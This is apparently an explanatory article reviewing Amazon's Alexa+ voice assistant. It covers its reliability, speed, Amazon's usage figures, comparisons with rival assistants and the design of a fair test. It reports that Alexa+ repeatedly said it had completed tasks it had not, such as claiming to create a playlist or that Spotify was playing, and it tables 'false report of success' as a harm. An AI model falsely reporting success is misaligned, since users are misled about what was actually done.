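The calendar looks dependable. Playing music through Spotify caused trouble twice, a year apart, apparently because of how the account or device was set up, and Alexa+ failed to explain the problem either time. The Uber results are harder to interpret, since one bad order in late 2025 could have been chance.

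Alexa+ may have become faster. The Verge measured waits of up to 15 seconds in autumn 2025, while Notebookcheck wrote in June 2026 that simple commands on older devices took "only a few seconds", though still noticeably longer than before. The reviewers used different devices, homes and requests, so the comparison is only weak evidence of improvement.

Alexa+ repeatedly said that it had done something when it hadn't. It told Pogue that it had created a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, then played the finale of a show. It could make playlists only on Amazon Music, and he was using Spotify. The original Alexa, with its scripted replies, probably made this mistake less often.

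### Amazon's usage figures

Amazon's own usage figure is much more favourable. When it fully released Alexa+ in the US in February 2026, Amazon said customers were "interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much overall". It added that they had moved from simple requests to deeper, more complex ones, while still using Alexa as they always had.

Amazon didn't define an interaction in that announcement, or say whether it was comparing the same customers before and after the upgrade. If it counts each turn of a conversation, someone who used to make ten one-sentence requests a day, and now answers a follow-up question after each one, could have twice as many interactions without Alexa+ doing anything more for them.

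Failed requests can raise the count too. Pogue spoke to Alexa+ five times in one attempt to hear Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", and ended up with silence. Another time, he had to tell it four times to order from a restaurant through Grubhub, a delivery service. If Amazon counts each of those remarks, these failures would be recorded as heavy use. A conversation that Follow-Up Mode picks up by mistake might also count.

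The customers were probably also keener than the average Echo owner, because most people in the US got Alexa+ during Early Access by asking for it or buying a new Echo. Many had also had it for less than a year, and people try things with a new gadget that they won't keep doing, such as asking for bedtime stories.

Even so, repeated failures are unlikely to explain the whole increase. People tend to stop talking to a speaker that isn't useful, and Amazon's figures covered a programme that tens of millions had joined. Wroclawski began speaking to his Echo devices much more often because he liked the new version. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Del Rey in July 2025 that use of traditional features such as music was also rising. That is stronger evidence than a rise in conversation alone, because playing a song normally takes one request.

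Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, reported similar growth on American televisions, where conversation volume was nearly double. The 40% increase is similarly ambiguous. Viewers may choose the first suggestion more often because it suits them better, or because comparing films by voice is tiresome.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Amazon's shopping assistant had had more than 400 million users in a year. This larger figure, from October 2026, has little to do with Echo devices because the assistant doesn't require one.

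There are no comparable figures for Britain. Amazon's count of British interactions stops at the launch, so it describes the original Alexa. Amazon does not appear to have said since then how many people in the UK use Alexa+, how many still use it after a few months, or how many have switched back to the original. The share who switch back would be especially useful, because nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Thalberg's complaint is rare or common.

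### How it compares with other assistants

Reviewers have mostly compared Alexa+ with its rivals only briefly. Del Rey thought it was far better at conversation than the original Alexa but no better than the voice modes of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Consumer Reports found Alexa+ comparable to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in general knowledge.

Pogue asked Alexa+ a well-known trick question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 feet away. It told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. He said Siri, Claude and ChatGPT all answered correctly, but one riddle is weak evidence of how well a home assistant works.

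Siri did better in two more practical comparisons. It had always controlled the kitchen curtain that Alexa+ overlooked for weeks. 9to5Mac reported that The Verge's smart home reviewer moved her shopping list to Siri and Apple's Reminders app after years of keeping it on her Echo devices. She blamed both Alexa+ and the Alexa app's redesign. Consumer Reports also found the Alexa app slower and clunkier than Apple's, Google's and Samsung's apps.

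The closest rival, Gemini for Home, has had similar problems. Google has been using it to replace the older Google Assistant on its speakers and displays. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* described a chaotic week with "a glint of something promising". Forkast reported that The Verge's podcast had found Gemini slower than its predecessor, the same complaint that Rotter made about Alexa+ on older devices. Android Authority's *Google Assistant ruined my smart home setup*, published in June 2026, was more positive, crediting Gemini with rescuing a home full of old Google displays and cameras.

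The similarity suggests that some of the problems come from replacing a fixed command system with an LLM, whichever company does it. But these reviewers had different homes and asked for different things, so their verdicts can't show which assistant is better.

### What a fair test would involve

In 2017 the digital agency 360i used software to put about 3,000 questions to Alexa and Google Home, and Google's assistant was six times more likely to answer correctly, Fortune (2017) reported. Alexa still had 70% of the market for voice-controlled speakers at the time, so most buyers were plainly not choosing a speaker by how accurately it answered test questions.

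A test for British homes should start with everyday requests: timers, alarms, lights, radio stations, songs and shopping lists. It could add a smaller group of newer tasks, such as booking a table through OpenTable or copying dates from a school letter. Testers should score the two groups separately, because in a combined score many successful timers would hide frequent booking failures.

They would also need to include the original Alexa, which is the most relevant comparison for an Echo owner deciding whether to upgrade. Without it, nobody can tell whether Alexa+ handles timers worse than the original did.

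A simple pass or fail would miss the differences between mistakes. The reviews contain at least four kinds of result.

| Result | Example from the reviews | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Moving a board meeting to Friday | None |
| Refusal | Saying that it can't create a song | The user has to do it another way |
| Wrong action | Ordering an Uber to the wrong address | The user has to notice and undo it |
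| False report of success | Saying that Spotify is playing | The user may not know that anything is wrong |

An assistant that completes 90% of tasks and refuses the rest could be more useful than one that completes 93% and gets the rest wrong without telling the user.

Testers should also measure delay from the end of the request until the light comes on or the song starts, since Alexa+ may say "I'm on it" some time before it does anything. They should publish times for the slowest tenth of responses as well as the typical time. If a speaker usually answers in two seconds but sometimes takes 15, the typical time alone would not show the long delays.

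The testers should repeat the tasks on several days, because a fault such as the one about Lake Neufeld may not recur on the second attempt. Some tasks should run for longer, since the apple pie recipe would have passed on the first day and failed a fortnight later.

Finally, the test needs enough attempts. Testers would need about 435 with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95%. Forty tasks read by 12 people would give 480. But if the 12 included two speakers for each of six accents, each accent would have only 80 attempts, and a 90% success rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Two people also can't represent a whole city, so a test of whether Alexa+ works as well in Glasgow as in London would need many more speakers from both.
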